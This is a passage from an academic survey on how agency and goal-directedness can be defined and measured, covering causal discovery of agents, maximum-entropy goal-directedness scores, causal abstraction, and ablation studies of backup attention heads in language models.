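Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which variables the experimenter chooses. If a harness always turns the mouse's first step to the right, an experimenter who records that step finds no agent, but an experimenter who records the tension in the same mouse's muscles finds one. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on this choice, and illustrate this dependence with the making of a thermometer.

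A designer draws a blueprint, *B*. The blueprint affects which thermometer, *T*, the workshop makes, and the thermometer affects whether the readings are correct, *C*. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop used another convention for interpreting blueprints, or if people measured temperature on another scale. The procedure therefore labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the readings a utility. Modellers who leave out a variable get different labels.

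| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

The thermometer is a decision only when the model omits the blueprint. The two verdicts are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism is different in each model. When the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the way the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, which stays the same when the scale changes. When the model omits the blueprint, the mechanism is which kind of thermometer gets made, which changes with the scale. In general, if a model omits a decision, the procedure labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions, and if a model omits a utility, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities.

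All three models contain an agent. In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, Kenton said that merging variables might change the number of agents and the labels, but probably not whether there is any agent at all. He said he had no results on this, and some mergers do remove the agent. If the experimenter records only whether the mouse moves, and not which way, its policy is always "move", wherever the cheese is, and she finds no agent.

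### Is the cheese an event or a mechanism?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the procedure also depends on which variables the modeller calls mechanisms, and that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees it and walks to it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues argue that the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when they are included.

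The side the cheese is on could belong to either layer. If it is an event the mouse sees, the mouse has one rule, "go towards the cheese", which it never needs to change. If it is part of the mechanism that determines which direction brings food, the mouse's policy is "go left" or "go right", and changes whenever the cheese moves.

Strictly, Algorithm 1 would stop with an error if given the version without mechanisms, because it requires a mechanism for every event. Adding the missing mechanisms improves the test, because the experimenter can then check whether the mouse would still go towards the cheese if that no longer got it fed. Suppose she moves the cheese to the opposite square whenever the mouse sets off towards it. A real mouse could learn to walk away from the cheese it sees, so she would find an agent even if the model included the cheese's position as an event. The objection is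 stronger for the toy with gauges, which never revises its rule and so passes the test only if the modeller leaves the gauges out.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of goal-directedness that needs no mechanism variables. This avoids the labelling problem, but they acknowledge that the result still depends heavily on which variables the modeller chooses to measure.

Ryan Carey, the online commenter who doubted that anyone can tell which parts of a physical system are its policy, also argued that an action can't influence the policy that produced it. The policy must therefore respond to some *representation* of what actions do, and it is unclear how accurate that representation has to be. Carey thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

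The appendix on repeated games, which Tom Everitt cited in reply, also helps here. The record of earlier rounds can serve as the representation, and the record's accuracy matters only if it affects how the policy changes.

But the modeller still has to decide how long a round is. Suppose a mouse goes back to the same side after finding cheese and switches sides after missing it. If each trip is a round, the mouse's policy changes when the cheese moves. If each day of a hundred trips is a round, "stay after a success, switch after a failure" is a fixed policy. The mouse will follow it even if someone makes it a bad rule by moving the cheese after every successful trip. Similarly, a language model with frozen weights may change its approach during a conversation. Whether its policy has changed depends on whether a round is one message or the whole conversation.

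### Does every claim about agency need a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can't measure a system's agency without first choosing a *reference frame*. They start from an account by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. They argue that each of these conditions requires a choice that the system doesn't make for us:

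- *Boundary.* When a person feels their way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *Source of action.* A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues for the point that a causal test of this depends on the variables in the model.
- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. We need some principle for dismissing goals like this one.
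- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

A frame is the set of all four choices. Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical, and they don't define frames mathematically or prove the main claim. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one could prefer frames that predict or explain more.

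Their claim about the source of action is that, in some cases, a system contains an agent under one plausible set of variables but not under another. The harnessed mouse is such a case, but the thermometer isn't, because all three models of it contain an agent. Even so, such cases don't show that the choice of variables is *arbitrary*, as Abel and colleagues call it. The speed of a passenger walking along a train depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but each question has a correct answer, and we usually know which one we are asking.

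The adaptation definition also settles some of these choices. Only changes in policy count, and a goal counts only if the policy responds to changes in how that goal is reached. The broken thermostat fails because it would keep the same setting whatever that setting did to the room. The definition doesn't settle where to draw the system's boundary or which variables to use. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) starts similarly, with agent and environment as just two interacting systems that an observer has picked out. Agency then depends on features of their interaction, such as how selective and persistent it is.

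### When is a simpler model faithful?

If the same system can be modelled in several ways, we need a way to tell whether the models agree. Jørgensen and colleagues provide one by adapting *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a coarse model correctly summarises a detailed one.

Each variable in the coarse model stands for a group of variables in the detailed model, and no two groups overlap. The modeller may leave some detailed variables out. She then supplies two translations: τ turns detailed outcomes into coarse outcomes, and ω turns interventions on detailed mechanisms into interventions on coarse ones. The coarse model is a *mechanised abstraction* if, for every intervention $\tilde y$ that ω translates,

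$$P_{\text{detailed}}(\tau(V) \mid \text{do}(\tilde y)) = P_{\text{coarse}}(V^{*} \mid \text{do}(\omega(\tilde y)))$$

where *V* stands for the detailed variables and *V*\* for the coarse ones. In other words, we can intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model, and the predictions must be the same. They must also match when nobody intervenes. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible setting of the coarse mechanisms has some detailed intervention that produces it.

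The two smaller models of the thermometer can pass this test against the full one. For example, if the scale changes, the full model predicts a new blueprint and hence a new thermometer. The model without the blueprint predicts the same new thermometer, even though its labels differ from the full model's.

Jørgensen and colleagues use abstraction to solve a puzzle about *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in such a system. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Neither agent's utility is the reward itself, although the whole system seems to pursue reward.

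Suppose the mouse is such a system. With the usual ice and cheese, the critic predicts a 0.70 probability of success on the right and 0.30 on the left, and the actor goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the critic swaps the two predictions and the actor goes left. But leave-one-out discovery holds the critic's policy fixed when it tests the actor, so it finds no direct arrow from the cheese's usual location to the actor's policy.

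Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, leaving out the critic gives a strong abstraction. The critic's best prediction for each action is the true expected reward, so choosing the action with the highest prediction always means choosing the one with the highest expected reward. The coarse model therefore has a single agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested this single-agent model but gave no general argument for it.

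Some simplifications give wrong results. Paul Christiano pointed out that one could plausibly draw the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as a chance variable. Standard analysis of that graph wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. Even the correct single-agent model can't represent interventions on the critic, because it has no variable for it. For example, if someone tampered with the critic so that it always favoured the left, the actor would go left even when the cheese was on the right.

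Two agents that want the same thing don't always form one agent either. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both currently choose 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so the pair can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so a single-agent model doesn't summarize the pair faithfully. It would if each agent assumed, when choosing, that the other would adjust to its choice.

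### Can parts that never adapt form an agent?

Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 gives conditions under which a coarse variable is *not* a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose policy varies with the mechanisms around it. The coarse model must be a strong abstraction, and two further conditions must hold:

1. The translation of the coarse variable's direct causes is one-to-one, so it never merges two different inputs.
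2. The mechanisms of the detailed variables that make up the coarse variable never respond to any other mechanism.

The proof compares any two settings of the other coarse mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting has a detailed intervention that produces it. The coarse variable's parts treat their inputs the same way under both interventions, and the translation preserves the distinctions between inputs, so the coarse variable has the same policy in both settings.

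The condition about inputs is needed because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a toy always steps towards a lamp, but the coarse model records only whether the lamp is on. If someone moves the lamp from the toy's right to its left, then in the coarse model the toy's policy for "lamp on" seems to change from "right" to "left".

Leaving out an input can have the same effect, and the two conditions as stated don't seem to exclude this. Suppose the actor is a fixed rule that takes the critic's predictions as input and picks the option with the highest one. The actor's mechanism never responds to anything. If the coarse model omits the critic, the actor has no inputs left to merge, so it meets both conditions. Yet its choice follows the reward, and the coarse model shows an adaptive agent. The result holds if the coarse model keeps everything that feeds into the fixed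 parts, or if whatever it omits doesn't adapt either. With that requirement added, the result explains why the toy with gauges looks like an agent only when the model omits the gauges.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how well a group can be modelled as one agent. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each vote on how much pollution to produce. Citizen *i* of country *c* has utility

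$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}q_c - b_{ci}q_c^2 - d_{ci}Q_W^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q_W$ is the world total. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The interventions reduce *a*, the appeal of pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. In the coarse model each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form, and a neural network learns how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into a change in the country's. The researchers trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

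| Voting method | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | reduced by 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | reduced by 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | increased by 9.3% |

Under VCG, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximises their total utility. A single agent is then an exact summary, so the remaining error comes from estimating the translation. Median voting has no such guarantee, but the model still predicts well. It predicts poorly under random dictator, where one randomly chosen citizen's preferences determine the country's choice. The country still pursues its dictator's goal each time, but that goal depends on a lottery, so a single stable goal is a bad summary of the country.

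Median voting also has the structure of a redundancy case. Suppose five citizens want pollution levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the country chooses 3. If a tax persuades the citizen who wants 5 to accept 4, the country still chooses 3. If it persuades everyone to accept one unit less, the country chooses 2. Most citizens' changes make no difference by themselves, so someone who taxed one citizen at a time might wrongly conclude that the country doesn't respond to its citizens. This follows from how medians work, but the simulation doesn't test it directly, because its interventions changed many citizens' preferences at once.

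### What relativity to a model can settle

Some apparent conflicts in redundancy cases disappear once we say which model we are using. A toy with an adaptive backup controller can be an agent even though its first controller isn't. A richer model can also separate cases that look the same in a smaller one, as it did with the antidote and Suzy's rock.

The harnessed mouse is a harder case because a faithful coarse model can leave out an agent. Suppose a detailed model includes the mouse's muscles and its steps, and a coarse one includes only the steps. The two agree about where the mouse goes if someone moves the cheese, changes the floor or forces the mouse to step left. The coarse model can therefore be a strong abstraction, even though only the detailed model contains a non-trivial agent. It fails to be one only if the translation must also cover removing the harness, because the mouse's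 steps would then start to follow the cheese. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately put few restrictions on the translation and leave further ones to the context. So whether the mouse counts as an agent still depends on which changes we insist on considering, just as it did when the experimenter had to decide whether to remove the guard.

When everyone already agrees on the variables, choosing a model doesn't help. For example, a model can include both a mouse's habit of turning right and what it has learned about the food, and we may still not know which explains why the mouse turned right today.

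## Do measures of goal-directedness avoid the redundancy problem?

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, measures how well a goal predicts what a system already does, rather than whether the system would adapt to a change. It gives a score instead of a yes or no, and the experimenter doesn't have to change how the world works. This might seem to avoid the problem of backups, which cause trouble by hiding how a system would respond to changes.

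### How the score works

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on one side or the other, with equal probability, and can go towards it or away. The modeller first guesses a goal, such as a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to work out how something with this goal might behave. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in other respects. For a single choice, these policies all have the form

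$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where *d* is the direction, *s* is the side the cheese is on, and β is how strongly the policy favours the better option. When β is zero the policy is a coin toss, and when β is infinite it always picks the better option.

The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse than a coin toss does. With *n* options, it is

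$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability this predictor gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss gets −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

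MEG gives every policy a score of zero for the empty goal of valuing all outcomes equally, because that goal predicts behavior no better than chance. MEG therefore doesn't need the extra condition that Jørgensen and colleagues added to deal with such goals.

### Full marks for a fixed policy

MacDermott and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 that a policy gets the maximum MEG score if it is the only optimal one. The score does not depend on why the system has that policy. If the cheese is always on the right, a toy that always goes right gets the maximum score of 0.69, the same as a hungry mouse that would follow the cheese anywhere. The adaptation definition, however, does not count the toy as an agent.

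The toy loses points only if the cheese moves during the trials. The formula gives these scores, assuming the mouse always heads for the cheese it sees:

| Trials with the cheese on the right | Toy that always goes right | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

In a stable environment, MEG therefore has the same difficulty as an experimenter who tests too narrow a range of settings.

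A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because they want to measure how unlikely a policy's performance is to happen by accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They mention that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

The missing sign matters when a system has several possible goals. Suppose a mouse always goes right, where it gets both cheese and water, and misses a nap on the left. It scores 0.69 for each of the three goals when they are measured separately. Adding a sign changes the nap's score to −0.69, but cheese and water still have the same score. The rough test of intention, which guaranteed one outcome at a time, implied that neither was a goal. MEG gives both the maximum score, even if the mouse cares about only one of them.

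### A guard who corrects some mistakes

Suppose a guard stands beside the mouse and, whenever it heads away from the cheese, carries it to the cheese with probability *r*. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but we can work out from their results how their measure treats it.

Heading for the cheese is always worth 1. Heading away is worth

$$r \times 1 + (1-r) \times (-1) = 2r - 1$$

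so heading for the cheese is better by 2(1 − *r*). This is positive whenever *r* is below 1. Heading for the cheese is then the only optimal policy, and by Proposition 3.2 a perfect mouse scores 0.69.

When *r* is 1, both directions are worth 1, so every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy that reaches this level is a coin toss, so every mouse has an MEG of zero. By Proposition 3.3, MEG is zero if the decision has no causal path to the utility. The proposition may not strictly apply here, since the mouse's choice still affects whether the guard has to pick the mouse up, which could be a path to the cheese. But its proof uses only the equality of expected utility across policies, so the argument still works here.

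| Chance that the guard corrects a mistake (*r*) | β that best predicts the 80% mouse | Score of the 80% mouse | Score of a perfect mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 6.93 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 69.3 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 1 | any | 0 | 0 |

The scores stay the same up to the last row because multiplying a utility by a constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't affect MEG. The guard multiplies the mouse's payoffs by 1 − *r* and adds *r*. A larger β makes up for the smaller difference between the payoffs, unless 1 − *r* is zero.

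This is an advantage over judging the mouse by how much its choice matters. With a guard who catches 99 mistakes in 100, the mouse's choice has almost no effect on whether it eats, but its score doesn't fall. The sudden drop at *r* = 1 is harder to accept, since the mouse itself may behave identically on either side of it. The drop would also be hard to measure. At *r* = 0.999, the mouse loses its cheese after only one wrong move in a thousand, so an experimenter who tried a few hundred wrong moves might easily see no failures and give the mouse a score of zero.

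MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, rather than as evidence that there is no goal. On that reading, zero is a reasonable score for the fully guarded mouse. The adaptation test can provide more evidence because it lets the experimenter remove the guard.

She could instead score the mouse on the direction it chooses, which the guard doesn't affect. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score on its own actions if the modeller allows enough possible utilities, so the toy that always goes right would get the maximum score too.

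The same jump occurs in a measure that Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) propose in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They object that measures such as MEG confuse a system's willingness to pursue a goal with its ability to reach it. Their score is the share of its ability that a system actually uses:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance with its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

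They tested eight language models in March and April 2025 on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights the model could measure only roughly. They estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements.

Suppose our 80% mouse is able to head for the cheese every time. With the guard, it gets the cheese with probability 0.8 + 0.2*r*, while a random mouse gets it with probability (1 + *r*)/2. The mouse's score is 0.6 for every *r* below 1. At *r* = 1 the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the score is undefined. That seems better than a score of zero, because in this situation we can't infer anything about willingness from performance.

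### When many policies succeed

An agent can also have several equally good ways to succeed. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent must get from the top left to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes blows it one square further up than it meant to go. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured MEG for an optimal policy at each size.

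| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal a neural network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Every policy in the table is optimal, yet the score for the true reward falls by half, from 37.8 to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. This explains the overall fall, but not why the score rises slightly after its low at three squares.

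The values in the last column stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewards only those squares predicts the policy well. An agent that would accept any of four squares therefore looks like one that wants only the nearest ones. Blocking the nearest squares would distinguish the two agents, but that requires an intervention.

Spare routes also lower the score that Xu and Rivera (2024) propose in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They don't test one particular goal. Instead, they ask how much likelier a policy is to turn up if we pick a random reward and optimise for it than if we pick a policy at random:

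$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimised for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{picked at random})}$$

In practice, a trained classifier estimates this ratio. In small random worlds, the policies it rated as more goal-directed tended to pass through places with more exits and were less likely to get stuck in one place.

If several policies are equally good for a reward, picking that reward produces each of them only some of the time. Xu and Rivera use this to argue, loosely, that short-sighted policies score low, because many policies share the same good first move. By the same reasoning, a mouse with two equally short corridors to the cheese scores lower for using one of them than it would if the other were closed. That seems wrong, because opening a second corridor doesn't make the mouse want the cheese any less.

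With a single move, the guard doesn't affect this score. If rewards are assigned to the two end squares, going right is best for half of all random rewards, and half of all random policies go right. The score is therefore 1, which is no evidence either way. The toy and the mouse both score 1.

Ties can be informative, though. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a maze with two equally short paths to its goal, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. The goal gave it no reason to prefer that path, so something else was also influencing its behaviour. An experimenter who checked only whether each move was optimal would miss this influence.

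### Adding interventions to the score

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit, but they leave this to future work.

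Suppose an experimenter scores the toy that always goes right, moves the cheese permanently to the left, and scores it again. The toy's policy is now the worst possible, but it still scores 0.69 if the score has no sign. She would have to either add the sign or combine the two sets of trials so that a single β has to fit both. With equal numbers of trials on each side, the combined score is 0 for the toy and 0.69 for a mouse that follows the cheese. But if only a tenth of the trials have the cheese on the left, the toy still scores 0.37. She therefore has to decide which changes to include and how to weight them, while the adaptation definition only requires her to find one change that makes a difference.

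She can't avoid the interventions by watching for longer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even perfect knowledge of an optimal agent's behaviour in one environment may not determine what it would do in another. They imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts their effects on its usual patients. It then treats patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit the earlier data equally well. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice.

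Their theorem gives an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one decision, so past behaviour is sometimes enough for a useful prediction. But an observer who has only watched a system with its backup in place may be unable to predict what the system would do without the backup.

### Measuring the information that passes through

A different approach is to measure how much of what happens in the world affects what the system does. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (October 2026) considers a system that has to match an unpredictable challenge with one of two responses. For the mouse, the challenge is which side the cheese is on. Information about it must travel from the mouse's senses to its choice, and from there to where it ends up. If the mouse fails with probability ε, below one half, each link must carry at least

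$$1 - h(\varepsilon)$$

bits, where *h* measures the uncertainty of an event with that probability. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time needs at least 0.28 bits. This is the MEG score of 0.19 in different units, because MEG uses natural logarithms.

The theorem applies only when information about the challenge can reach the outcome solely through the mouse's choice, and the guard provides another route. If he corrects 60% of mistakes, a mouse that moves at random also gets the cheese 80% of the time. Anyone who ignored the guard would conclude that at least 0.28 bits passed through the mouse's choice, when none did. The theorem also excludes cases where one fixed response usually works, so it can't be used to credit a toy that always turns right when the cheese is always on the right.

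When the backups are in the environment, the experimenter can detect them by varying them at random. For example, the mouse with two feeders goes right if at least one feeder is on. If the experimenter sets each feeder by tossing a coin, each one alone carries about 0.31 bits of information about which way the mouse goes. The paper gives a harder case, in which the output is 1 only when exactly one of two random inputs is 1. Neither input alone carries any information about the output, but together they determine it, so she has to look at them jointly to find their influence.

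We can't tell from information alone whether a system is good at its task. In the paper's simulation, a controller that corrected disturbances succeeded 79% of the time and one that did the reverse succeeded 21% of the time, although the same amount of information passed through each. This parallels the mouse that scores 0.69 for running away from cheese. The paper also notes that a good controller may erase a small disturbance completely, so the absence of a lasting effect is not evidence against agency.

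In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) look inside the system because they argue that behaviour alone is misleading. They argue that an agent must have information-processing rules that change as a result of its own activity. This excludes the toy that always goes right but includes a mouse that learns. A guard makes no difference as long as the mouse can still learn.

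A backup *inside* the system is still a problem, because Kagan and colleagues classify a system by the most advanced processing it contains. If the toy has a fixed controller and a second one on standby that can learn, it meets their condition even on days when the second controller does nothing. If the second controller follows a fixed rule instead, the toy fails the condition, even if that controller takes over whenever the cheese moves and always steers the right way. Because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, they don't have to call the toy with the learning backup an agent. But they do have to deny that the toy with the fixed-rule backup is one, although it would pass the adaptation test.

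### Is there an objective fact to measure?

Kagan and colleagues want agency to be a feature of the system, not of the observer's perspective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

One of their objections is about cases where nothing the system does makes a difference. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese where there is none, and another that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Every policy is then optimal, so they argue that any agent counts as directed towards anything it can't influence. They are unsure whether Proposition 3.3 deals with the black hole. The black hole case has the same structure as the total guard, so the proof's argument applies and the score is zero. In response to a similar point, they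 say that all behaviours would still be *equally* goal-directed. That is true, but if all behaviours score zero, MEG doesn't attribute the goal to any of them.

Their objection about how specifically to describe goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or not to be hungry. The CliffWorld agent, which seemed to want only the nearest squares, is a real example. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. On this view, "it wants cheese" and "it wants water" are equally good descriptions of a mouse that always finds both on the right.

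That is reasonable while the two stay together, but not once someone separates them and the mouse follows the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also recommend simulating systems under varying conditions to see how goal-directed behaviour arises, and such simulations could separate the two. Their argument is therefore more convincing against scores from a single environment than against the idea that a mouse can want one thing and not another.

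They also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goals, because the same goal can have many different internal forms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This test is limited, since a goal might be easier to detect in a network's activity than in its weights. Arghal and colleagues found a rough map in their language model's activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and its goal.

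## What does redundancy do to intervention tests on trained neural networks?

Researchers can switch off one part of a trained neural network, give the network exactly the same input as before and compare the outputs. Nobody can rerun a mouse's day this way with one brain cell missing. The method, called *ablation*, is a but-for test, so it can miss a part's contribution when a backup inside the network takes over.

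### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It attributes most of this behavior to 26 *attention heads*, units that move information from one position in the text to another. Three of these, the "name movers", copy the correct name to the output.

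Wang and colleagues measured success by how much higher the network scored "Mary" than "John". The average difference was 3.56 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 35 to 1. They then knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated names. The difference fell by only 5%, which still leaves odds of about 29 to 1. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers identified the eight most influential "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others did different things, such as copying both names equally.

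They guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and removed one layer at a time. In their examples, when they removed an attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower the leading answer's score, now lowered it less. Both effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

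McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *total effect* is what happens when they remove the layer and let the rest of the network react. The *direct effect* is what happens when they remove it and hold everything else at its actual value. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be larger because a missing layer should also disrupt the layers after it. Measuring the direct effect is like holding Billy's rock at "doesn't hit" while removing Suzy's throw. That intervention is strange to imagine with rocks but easy in a network, where the experimenter can set every value.

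### Searching for hidden causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these findings with the philosophy of causation and classifies the backup heads as preemption. In a case of overdetermination, by contrast, either of two neurons might be able to push a third, which predicts country names, close to its maximum. If one of the two responds to geographical terms and the other to political terms, removing either makes little difference in a text that contains both kinds of term. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that unchanged behaviour after an ablation may not show that the missing part had no role.

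Mueller says that simple ablation finds the main component in a case of preemption and misses only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, removing the main component doesn't change the output either, just as the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers changed the output little enough to overlook, and Wang and colleagues found them by measuring direct effects.

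Mueller recommends several remedies. Researchers can remove the components they have already found and search again, which should reveal a backup. They can also search over sets of components instead of single ones, or switch on a component that is normally off. In the country example, activating the geography neuron in a text about neither subject would show that it is enough by itself. More varied texts also help, because two components that are active together in one kind of text may not be in another.

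Wang and colleagues tested whether their simplified circuit of 26 heads was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and comparing the results. There are about 67 million possible sets to remove, so testing them all would take a lot of computation. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads revealed little difference. But a search that built up the set step by step found one for which the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference, which showed that the circuit had left out something important.

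Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the advice to remove and look again into a cheaper procedure. They start with a known set of main components *S* and score every other component *u* by

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ once } S \text{ is gone} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

An idle backup gets a high score because it matters only after *S* is gone. A component whose importance doesn't change gets a score near zero, whether it always matters or never does. They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can't always tell a perfectly idle backup from an irrelevant component.

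When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the score difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. If we pick one of the eight backups and one other head at random, their method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network did so 67% of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell from 94% to 40%, so it was detecting backups for the name movers in particular. They also used the method to complete circuits in eight other models, and in all eight it did better than adding the same number of components at random.

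### Does a backup switch on, or does a brake come off?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the apparent repair comes from parts that are always active and work against the main component, rather than from backups that wait until another part fails. A car would behave similarly if its driver always braked in proportion to the engine's pull. If the engine weakened, the driver would brake less, and the car would slow down less than expected, even though no second engine had started.

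Full ablation can't separate the two explanations, because it compares only "present" with "absent". Ahmad and colleagues therefore adjusted the main signal gradually in four models that judged statements true or false. They describe the contribution of a later component *r* to the right answer as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is missing and −1 when it is reversed. The term $\text{own}_r$ is what *r* contributes without the signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, *r* opposes the signal and contributes more as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switched on would instead stay level until the signal fell below some threshold, then rise.

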